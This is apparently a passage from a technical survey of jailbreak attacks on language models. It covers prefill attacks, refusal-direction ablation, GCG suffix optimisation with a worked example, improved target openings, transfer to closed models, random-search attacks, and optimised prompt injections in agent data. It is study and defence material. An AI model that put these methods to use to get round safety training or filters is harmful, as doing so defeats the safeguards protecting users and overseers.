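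In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of opening, including agreement, on 179 harmful requests. They counted a kind as successful on a request if any of its five versions worked. Averaged over six recent models, a generic "Sure, I can help you with that" succeeded on 19.6% of requests. An opening that also named the request succeeded on 47.1%, which supports Zou and colleagues' choice in 2023 to do the same. The best kind of opening succeeded on 73.7%, so agreement was far from the most effective opening on these models.

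When a model reasons before it answers, the success of a prefill can depend on which stage it fills. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill on the reasoning stage of the larger gpt-oss model, and together these succeeded on only 25% of requests. Success rose to 99% or more when they left the reasoning stage empty and prefilled the final answer, which someone who can only type a prompt cannot do.

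Developers can also train models to recover from a bad start. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. However, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

### A direction that mediates refusal

The experiments so far treat the model as a box that produces probabilities. Others looked inside it at the moment before the reply begins. Each layer of the network represents each token as a vector of numbers, its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations at the template tokens between the request and the reply, for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They subtracted one average from the other:

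r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gave one candidate vector for each layer and template token, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. They then edited activations while the model ran. With r̂ as r scaled to length one, they could remove the direction from an activation h,

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

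or add r to push the model towards refusing. They tried both on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless ones, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

The effect was weaker in some conditions. With the direction permanently removed from its weights, the smallest Llama 2 chat model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it ran without its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 22.6% when it ran with it.

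In the same paper, Arditi and colleagues studied how a suffix might use this mechanism. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests normally produced strong activation along the refusal direction at the last token before the reply, even with a random suffix attached. With an adversarial suffix, the activation looked much like that for harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attend to the harmful request, but they had shifted to the suffix. But the paper tested only one suffix on one model, so this experiment alone can't show that suffixes generally work this way.

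Later work has made "a single direction" look too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 types of refusal and found that the directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the direction for refusal from one for harmfulness. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction and leave the harmfulness direction in place, so a model may comply while its activations still mark the request as harmful.

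Zhang and colleagues also found that many models began to refuse again when they inserted the template's marker for the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. Using the activations at that marker, a simple classifier distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. Forcing the first words of the reply evidently doesn't erase the information a model needs to refuse.

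The method has also worked on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and confirmed that adding or removing them had the expected effects.

### Suffixes that capture attention

Attention is the part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suffix can influence the reply only through it. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this influence in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, using far more data than the single suffix above. They optimised 1,200 GCG suffixes on a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using one request for each suffix, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions.

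Researchers first took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply. Nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text made only some of them fail. The researchers then took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same instruction. When they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

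They also measured how much of that output came from the suffix. If a is the total attention output at the last template token and s is the part contributed by the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

⟨s, a⟩ / ‖a‖²

and the values for all the tokens in the input add up to one. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds, among them handwritten orders to comply, and the contribution of the harmful request nearly disappeared. Dominance also went with generality. Across 350 suffixes, its correlation with the share of instructions on which a suffix worked was 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest.

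A correlation of that size leaves much unexplained, but an intervention also supports the link. When Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled down the strongest 1% of the attention contributions to the template tokens, attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models. General ability fell by at most about two percentage points. The suffixes came from ordinary GCG runs, so the test doesn't show what an attacker who knew about the change could do.

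A suffix seems to affect more of the reply than its opening words. Even after the researchers prefilled the opening agreement, blocking attention from the suffix still made most attacks fail. Prefilling also worked better with a GCG suffix than with a meaningless one. A search that only tries to make a few words likely therefore tends to find suffixes that also weaken refusal in the rest of the reply. The loss doesn't measure this effect, which may be why suffixes with equally low loss differ so much in how well they work.

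### When the opening does not bring the answer

Zhu and colleagues read and labelled 800 replies to GCG attacks on four models. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, realistic and on topic. By that standard, about 90% failed. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused and usually produced the targeted opening, then stopped or drifted off topic. One reply to a request about planting a bomb on a plane gave advice about planting seeds.

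Attacks with lower loss drew fewer refusals but more evasive replies, and over 80% still failed. Zhu and colleagues then prefilled the exact target, so that the result did not depend on the optimiser. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate hardly rose. Even a search that always produced the exact target would therefore have made these models look robust.

The automatic judges understated this failure. On Gemma 2, at least one standard judge gave a success rate of nearly 40%, compared with about 10% from the human labels.

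The target's wording also made Llama 3 harder to attack. The model tends to begin helpful replies with "Here" and seldom with "Sure", so the search had to optimize for an unnatural first word. Deleting "Sure" from the target lowered the final loss and raised the success rate.

Because loss predicts success poorly, a search may find a working suffix and discard it. Nurlanov and colleagues tested this on Llama 2. When their search returned only the suffix with the lowest loss, it succeeded 42% of the time, about the same as GCG with equal computation. They then recorded the whole search and took 100 suffixes from it, half for low loss and half from different stages. They used a classifier to check which ones produced harmful replies. The success rate rose to 78% with a single final attempt and 80% with several, and most of the gain came from checking the replies.

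### Better-chosen openings

AdvPrefix keeps the token-forcing loss but changes the opening that the attack tries to force. For each target model and request, uncensored models write many candidate openings. The method scores each candidate on how often the target model gives a full harmful answer after the opening is prefilled, and on how likely the model is to produce that opening before the search starts. It has to balance the two criteria because a longer opening makes a full harmful answer more likely but is harder to produce.

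An attack can also target several openings at once by minimising −log Σ p(yₚ | θ), where the sum runs over those openings. If two openings have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, compared with 1.20 for the first opening alone.

The table gives GCG's success rates with the usual target and with a single AdvPrefix target. GCG optimised either a 40-token suffix or a 40-token prompt that replaced the written request.

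| Model | Suffix, usual target | Suffix, AdvPrefix | Whole prompt, usual target | Whole prompt, AdvPrefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 39% | 42% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 70% | 14% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 54% | 47% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 51% | 7% | 51% |

The optimiser was the same throughout, so the differences come from the target. Zhu and colleagues used one judge both to choose the openings and to score the attacks, which could inflate the method's scores, but they report similar relative gains with three other judges. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach in an attack that adjusts the prompt's vectors instead of its tokens. It changes the target's wording after each failure, and counts an attack as successful even if the exact opening never appears.

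### Rewarding whole answers

Geisler and colleagues went back to the true goal. They score sampled replies with a judge model and search for a prompt that maximises the expected score,

E[ R(y) ], with y drawn from p(· | x)

where R is close to 1 for a harmful reply and close to 0 for a harmless one. Sampling breaks the chain of gradients between the prompt and the score, so they use REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the gradient of the expected score equals, up to a constant factor, the expectation of R(y) × ∇ log p(y | x). In practice they compare each of K sampled replies with the average score of the others:

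weight of reply i = Rᵢ − (average R of the other K − 1 replies)

If three replies score 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −½ and −½. The search then looks for tokens that make the harmful reply more likely and the two refusals less likely. If all three score 0, as is normal at the start of an attack on an aligned model, the weights are all 0 and give the search no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore seed the samples with the usual target text, "Sure, here is", and add a small constant that pushes the search away from refusals. The search can then move away from that target. In one run on Llama 3, the target became less likely again after the model had begun to give harmful answers in other words.

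The tests used 200 behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark. With the same optimiser, GCG, the new objective raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna. The search and the final evaluation used the same judge, so some of the gain could come from prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. A second optimiser, which used a different judge during the search, gained less, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

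The largest relative change came on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains the model to disrupt its own harmful output. Attacks using the usual target succeeded 2% of the time, and using the reward raised this to 23%. For requests where the attack had already worked on the undefended model, Geisler and colleagues used those harmful answers as seeds and reached 50%. Much of the defence's apparent strength had come from testing it with an attack that aimed for one particular opening.

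## Greedy Coordinate Gradient and the transfer of its suffixes

AdvPrefix raised GCG's success rates without changing how GCG searches. Zou and colleagues published that search method in July 2023. It was the first automated search to make aligned chat models comply reliably, but nearly all of its parts already existed. Most came from HotFlip and AutoPrompt, two methods developed for other problems.

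### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

A language model's first layer looks up a vector for each token. This is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of token vectors. The one-hot vector has V numbers, one for each vocabulary entry, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Only one-hot vectors represent real tokens, but the loss is a smooth function of all V numbers, so one backward pass through the network gives a gradient entry for every token in the vocabulary.

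Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this gradient to fool a program that sorted news stories into four topics, reading them character by character. If J is the classifier's loss, the estimated effect of changing character a to character b at one position is

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible change at every position. HotFlip tries the changes with the most promising estimates, keeping several partly altered texts at a time. Changing at most 10% of the characters, it made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the stories with high confidence.

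HotFlip did much worse when it replaced whole words than when it replaced single characters. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review also changes the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements that should preserve the meaning. Under those rules, they fooled a sentiment classifier on 2% of the reviews it had got right. Zou and colleagues suspect that strong attacks on chat models took until 2023 partly because earlier work focused on classifiers, where an attack has to preserve the meaning.

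In 2019 Wallace and colleagues used a similar search to find token sequences that work on any input, which they called universal adversarial triggers. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) confirmed the effect on a sentiment classifier, where a five-token trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%.

HotFlip's linear estimate, like ARCA's, can be badly wrong. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens. It picks a position, takes the k tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each and keeps the one that performs best. Shin and colleagues were searching for prompts that would reveal what language models had learned, not trying to attack them. With the tokens from the search, which were mostly nonsense, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared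 with 85.2% for a prompt they had written by hand.

### One step of GCG

GCG draws up AutoPrompt's shortlist for every position of the suffix at once. It starts with a request followed by a meaningless suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and tries to lower the token-forcing loss by repeating five operations:

1. It runs the model forward and backward once to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position.
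2. For each position, it shortlists the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. It makes B copies of the suffix. In each copy it picks a position at random and replaces the token there with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all B copies and computes the true loss of each.
5. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens, with k = 256 and B = 512. The shortlists therefore held 5,120 swaps in total, and each step tested about a tenth of them. The Llama models of the time had vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, so testing every single-token swap would have taken about 640,000 runs of the model per step.

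AutoPrompt would use all 512 runs on one position, so the step achieves little if no swap there helps much. GCG can take an improvement at any position. Zou and colleagues describe this difference as a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect.

In the published algorithm, the fifth operation keeps the best new copy even if it has a higher loss than the suffix it replaces. The search can therefore leave a suffix that no single swap would improve.

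An attacker normally sends text rather than token numbers, and the target's tokenizer may split that text into different tokens from those the search chose. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, therefore reject any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. Their version of GCG puts tokens on both sides of the attacker's instruction, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) uses the same loss to optimise tokens placed before the request, so the method isn't limited to suffixes.

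### A worked example

Take a suffix with two positions and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, whose vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3. Let u be the number at the first position and v the number at the second, and suppose the loss is

L = (u − 1)² + (v − 3)²/4

The suffix starts as A A, so the loss is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. There, the slope of the loss is −2 in u and −1.5 in v. Each token's gradient entry is the slope times the token's number. For A, B and C, the entries are 0, −2 and −6 at the first position and 0, −1.5 and −4.5 at the second. With k = 2, the shortlist at each position holds B and C. The table shows all four swaps, ranked by gradient.

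| Swap | Estimated change | Estimated new loss | True new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C at the first position | −6 | −2.75 | 6.25 |
| C at the second position | −4.5 | −1.25 | 1 |
| B at the first position | −2 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| B at the second position | −1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

Substituting C at the first position ranks highest by gradient but is the worst of the four choices. The loss falls as u increases from 0 to 1, where it reaches its minimum, but C is at 3. The estimated loss of −2.75 is also impossible, since this loss can't be negative.

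Making the swap with the best estimate would nearly double the loss. If AutoPrompt were working on the first position, it would test B and C there and choose B, with a loss of 2.25. If GCG's random batch includes all four swaps, GCG finds that C at the second position lowers the loss to 1. In the next step, C at the first position again has the best gradient estimate, but its true loss is 4. GCG picks B instead, which brings the loss to 0.

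### The cost of a suffix

A full run of 500 steps tests 256,000 suffixes and computes 500 gradients. If one suffix in a million worked, as in the brute-force cases of Carlini and colleagues, 256,000 random draws would include a working one about 23% of the time. To justify computing gradients, GCG has to succeed more often than that when working suffixes are this rare.

*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GCG took over 80 seconds per step on two A100 graphics processors, or about 12 hours per run. The settings Zou and colleagues chose could also be improved. In *Claudini*'s tests, tuning them automatically lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26.

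### AdvBench and the results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark they wrote for the purpose. Half of it is 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The other half is 500 harmful behaviours, written as requests, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested attacks on the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests in AdvBench, one at a time. It also optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. Each method optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps.

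| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single requests | One suffix, its 25 requests | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

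The exact-string results are the best evidence that the search itself works, because a random prompt has practically no chance of making a model produce a given 16-token sentence, and no judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded.

On the requests, by contrast, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG against Vicuna, although it dates from 2020. A shortlist, exact re-evaluation and a target opening that agrees to the request were evidently enough to break this model. Comparing substitutions across all positions mattered more on Llama 2, which was harder to attack, and on the exact strings. So text attacks failed in early 2023 partly because of which attacks researchers had tried and which goal they had set. Carlini and colleagues had used ARCA and GBDA to try to force a toxic phrase, which is a different task from getting a model to agree to a request.

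Oddly, in the table's results for Llama 2, the suffix that GCG built for 25 requests worked on 84% of new ones, while suffixes tailored to a single request worked only 56% of the time. The search over 25 requests used far more computation, which may explain the difference. But the 84% comes from a single suffix, so it may also have been luck.

The success rates on requests are probably higher than the rate of useful harmful answers. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) point out in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that the original evaluation counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple checks on how a reply begins substantially overstate GCG's success compared with GPT-4o's judgement of the reply's meaning. The requests are also repetitive. Meade and colleagues counted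 25 that contain the word "bomb", so some of the "new" requests closely resembled those in the training set.

### One suffix for many requests and models

To build a universal suffix s, GCG adds up the losses for several requests x₁ … x_m, each with its own target opening:

minimise over s: L₁(x₁ ‖ s) + L₂(x₂ ‖ s) + … + L_m(x_m ‖ s)

Greedy Coordinate Gradient scales down any large gradient before adding it to the others, so that one request can't dominate the shortlist of token substitutions. The search starts with a single request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this works better than starting with all the requests.

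The sum can also include losses from several models. Their gradients can be added directly only if the models share a tokenizer, because the entry for token 4,071 has to refer to the same token in each. Vicuna and Guanaco, another chat model built on LLaMA, share one. Each added term requires more computation, and a run with 25 requests takes up to 6.4 million evaluations for each model.

Zou and colleagues made two suffixes with the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third with those two models and both sizes of Guanaco. They attached these suffixes to 388 new requests and sent the combined prompts to closed models without further search. They also tried joining the three into one long suffix.

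| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

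The last row contains the figures that made the paper famous, although its text gives 53.6% for GPT-4 and its table gives 46.9%. These are ensemble results, meaning that the attacker tries up to four suffixes on each request and needs only one to work. No single suffix succeeded on more than about a third of requests to GPT-4. PaLM 2 had even more chances to fail, because the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, so its 66.0% is not comparable with the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

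Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the long input and responded with a clarifying question.

Running the search for longer didn't always help either. In the run with four source models, transfer to closed models improved during the first half, while the loss was falling quickly, then got worse in the second half as the loss levelled off. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the later swaps exploited peculiarities of the source models. They had selected the suffixes with the lowest loss, so stopping earlier might have given higher transfer rates. But an attacker can't tell from the loss when to stop and would have to test suffixes on the target or another model.

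Some of the best results in the paper combined token search with natural language. One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 even with a suffix, spent at most 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them to work. Replacing "Generate instructions" with "Create a tutorial" was often enough. The researchers also got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that substituted other words for the key terms in the request.

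### How universal the suffixes are

Doubts about transfer appeared within months. In October 2023, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* reported that a suffix optimised on Vicuna 7B did much worse on other models. Meade and colleagues ran the first large test of transfer, on 13 open models. They later gave their paper a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

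A later study repeated the GCG search with the same three groups of source models as Zou and colleagues, producing three suffixes for each group. It used a more varied set of AdvBench requests and judged the replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content. Because some models comply with certain harmful requests even without a suffix, the study measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the success rate of the requests alone.

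The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B, but the average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all trained with RLHF or direct preference optimisation. Optimising suffixes directly on such models often worked little better. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B gained four points on that model and didn't transfer to Llama 2 7B. Of three suffixes optimised on both sizes of Llama 2 together, two produced no harmful replies, even to the requests used in the search.

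Meade and colleagues did reproduce part of the original paper with its method of judging, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They closely matched the white-box results on Vicuna, but found larger differences on Llama 2, where their three suffixes varied widely. They don't deny that transferable suffixes exist, but claim that most GCG runs fail to find one and that a suffix from one group of models fails on the majority of others.

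That distinction matters more to a tester than to an attacker, who can run the search many times, keep the best suffix and use it wherever it works. A developer who runs GCG three times without finding a working suffix may have missed one by chance.

Meade and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to how developers trained them. To test this, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B to imitate replies from the chat version. The copy seemed just as safe on plain requests, giving harmful replies to 0.2% of them. But GCG broke the copy within its first few steps and took much longer to break the original. Because both models had the same base, this is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse by imitation without acquiring the original's resistance to GCG.

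The study by Meade and colleagues is weaker evidence that preference training makes a model robust. They call the preference-trained models "extremely hard to jailbreak", but they tried only GCG, with a limit of 24 hours per search. The later search by Nurlanov and colleagues succeeded 80% of the time on Llama 2. GCG, like ARCA in 2023, had missed vulnerabilities because it wasn't a good enough attack.

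### Why some suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues wrote in a later, undated account, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that the suffixes transfer "for reasons not fully understood". Their earlier paper had offered the partial explanation that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and research on image classifiers had shown that attacks transfer well between a model and an imitation of it. This explanation fits the suffixes' high success rate on GPT-3.5 and low success rate on Claude 2.

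It can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes also worked on Claude 1 for 47.9% of requests, and Vicuna wasn't trained on Claude's replies. Zou and colleagues also optimised suffixes on LLaMA models that were trained on Claude's replies, and those suffixes had the highest average transfer to a group of closed models. Their explanation predicts that Claude in particular would become easier to attack, but an average over several models doesn't show whether it did.

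Some suffixes may transfer because parts of them make sense. One contained a recognisable instruction to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in it, which is close to the response the search was optimising for, and any chat model that reads English might follow it. Zou and colleagues had the impression that searches over several requests and models produced such fragments more often, but other successful suffixes had much less structure.

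Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the models' activations. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 trials per model. For each trial, they measured how far the suffix moved the model away from its refusal direction r:

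push = ⟨a, r⟩ − ⟨a′, r⟩

where a is the activation for the request alone and a′ the activation with the suffix added. A suffix with a push one standard deviation larger had higher odds of success on all four models. The odds were about 3.6 times as high on Llama 3.2 and about 35 times as high on Llama 2. Changes at right angles to the refusal direction also mattered, but less consistently. The similarity in meaning between the old and the new request explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

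These results concern transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only with Llama 3.2, which has one billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, which has three billion. Suffixes from Llama, the more resistant model, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. Suffixes with a larger push were again more likely to succeed when transferred from Llama to Qwen. Too few transferred from Qwen to Llama to show a pattern.

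To check whether the push causes transfer, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewards it. At the best of six strengths for this term, the share of successful trials on Llama 3.2 rose from about 1.4% to 2.1%. The increase fits their account, but if the push mattered as much as the correlations suggest, the gain might have been bigger. The push describes what a successful suffix does inside a model, but it doesn't explain why text tuned on one model should have the same effect on another.

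Ben-Tov and colleagues had more success with the mechanism they studied, in which the suffix dominates attention just before the reply. They used it to make GCG's suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases, with no extra computation. Here too, the gain was in the range of requests a suffix works on, not the range of models.

### Newer models

Plain GCG has become less effective against some newer open models, even with full access to their weights. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that a standard run, with 20 tokens, 500 steps and 512 candidates, succeeded on 77% of requests to a Mistral model but only 5% on Llama 3 8B. The paper attributes the difference to Meta's safety training. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that GCG succeeded less often on larger open models, and more often on requests involving code than on the usual safety prompts.

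The 5% figure may understate Llama 3's vulnerability to GCG, because much of the model's apparent resistance disappeared when Zhu and colleagues chose a better target opening. Even with the usual kind of target, Zhu and colleagues measured a success rate of 16% and Geisler and colleagues measured 35%, though both used different requests and judges from those behind the 5% figure.

Luo and Han (2026) provide the best recent comparison for closed models in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They sent 100 harmful requests to six models, both with and without GCG suffixes made on other models. They tried each request 15 times in each condition and counted it as a success if at least one reply was harmful.

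| Model | Request alone | With GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 42% |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

The equal number of attempts makes the comparison fairer than most. Repeating the requests without suffixes got GPT-3.5 to comply with 56% of them, so a large part of the 99% doesn't come from the suffixes. On GPT-4o the suffixes helped slightly. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with two requests with the suffixes and five without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Another transferred attack from a token search reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 in the same test, so the model doesn't resist all such attacks.

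Developers have also had time to prepare. Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. A closed service may run filters that catch gibberish before it reaches the model. Outside testers can't tell whether an attack failed because of such a filter or because of better training.

Hofer and colleagues found the same barrier in prompt injection. They planted optimised text in the emails, calendars and other data that an AI agent reads, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email, which avoids the problem of judging replies. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Injections optimised on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, but injections optimised over several tasks transferred to new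 tasks on the same model. Zou and colleagues and Meade and colleagues had also found that a suffix that works on a model often works for many requests, and that changing the model is much more likely to break it than changing the request.

Suffixes can still transfer to stronger models when the goal isn't a harmful answer. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) optimised suffixes on Llama and Qwen models to make them reason for longer about school mathematics problems. The same suffixes lengthened the outputs of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and of DeepSeek-R1, without making their answers less accurate. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, not to keep their reasoning short, so safety training may be what stops GCG's suffixes from getting harmful answers out of newer models. But making a model write more is also easier, since any confusing text might do it.

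## Random search and repeated sampling without gradients

GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to test, so it needs the model's weights. An attacker who sees only the output can still change tokens at random and keep the changes that help, as long as the output provides a score, such as the probability of the target prefix. The score lets the search build on partial progress, while brute force has to find a complete solution at once. A combination lock with ten wheels of ten digits has ten billion settings, but if it clicked whenever a wheel reached the right digit, anyone could open it in at most 100 tries. Token positions are less independent than wheels, but a search guided by a score has a similar advantage over brute force.

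### Random search on top of a written template

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) add a 25-token suffix to the prompt. At each step, they replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix and keep the change if it raises the probability that the reply starts with a chosen token, usually "Sure". Each search runs for up to 10,000 steps. They allowed ten restarts but seldom needed more than one.

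The suffix follows a long, manually written template that wraps the request in rules about how the reply must begin and which refusal phrases it must avoid. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned these rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then tested the attack on 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the reply ten out of ten. The table separates the parts of the attack. "Self-transfer" means starting the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

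| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | not reported | 100% |

The template never worked on the Llama models without random search. On GPT-4o, the wording of the template mattered more than the search. The standard template scored 0% and random search barely helped, while a template rewritten for GPT-4o reached 72% before any search. Wording also mattered more on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG suffixes. The standard template reached 12% with search and self-transfer, but a different prompt that included an example of a harmful answer reached 90% alone and 100% with search.

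On closed models, the template can also make the score that the search needs available. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an attacker could see the probability of "Sure" only after a prompt had pushed it into the top 20. Identical queries also gave slightly different probabilities, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so the search sometimes kept a change that had scored higher only by chance.

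Anthropic's models returned no probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues sent them prompts optimised on GPT-4. These worked on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet and on none to Claude 3 Opus. When Luo and Han tried the attack in 2026 without a new search on each target, it succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama 3, 44% to Claude Sonnet 4, 9% to GPT-4o and 2% to Llama 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 100% on both GPT-4o and Llama 2 by adapting the attack to those models.

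Knowledge of the target can also narrow a search that uses no readable text. Andriushchenko and colleagues won a 2024 competition to find secret trigger strings that the organisers had planted in five versions of Llama 2. A vocabulary of 32,001 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. The team compared the models' token vectors to find the tokens that training had changed most, which left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models. Fifty candidates allow only about 300 million five-token strings, few enough for random search.

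### Starting from a hundred neutral tokens

In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) also removed the template and the harmful request. They replaced the user's message with 100 tokens, initially all exclamation marks, and searched for a sequence that makes the model begin its reply with the target prefix of an AdvBench request. They call this task junking. By their account, Geiping and colleagues had already found such sequences with GCG in 2024. Rando and Vaiter wanted to know whether a much cruder method could also find them.

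Their search uses the token-forcing loss and repeats three operations:

1. It moves to the next position in the sequence, going back to the first after the last.
2. It draws five tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and computes the loss with each of them in that position.
3. It keeps the best of the five if it lowers the loss, and otherwise leaves the sequence alone.

A budget of 100,000 evaluations allows 20,000 steps. The search therefore visits each position 200 times and makes 1,000 random draws there. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so this covers only about 3% of the possible replacements at each position. Even so, the average loss came close to zero on all four models within about 10,000 steps, and most of the final sequences produced the target opening exactly or almost exactly.

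| Model | Attack success rate | Average evaluations to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 34,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,000 |

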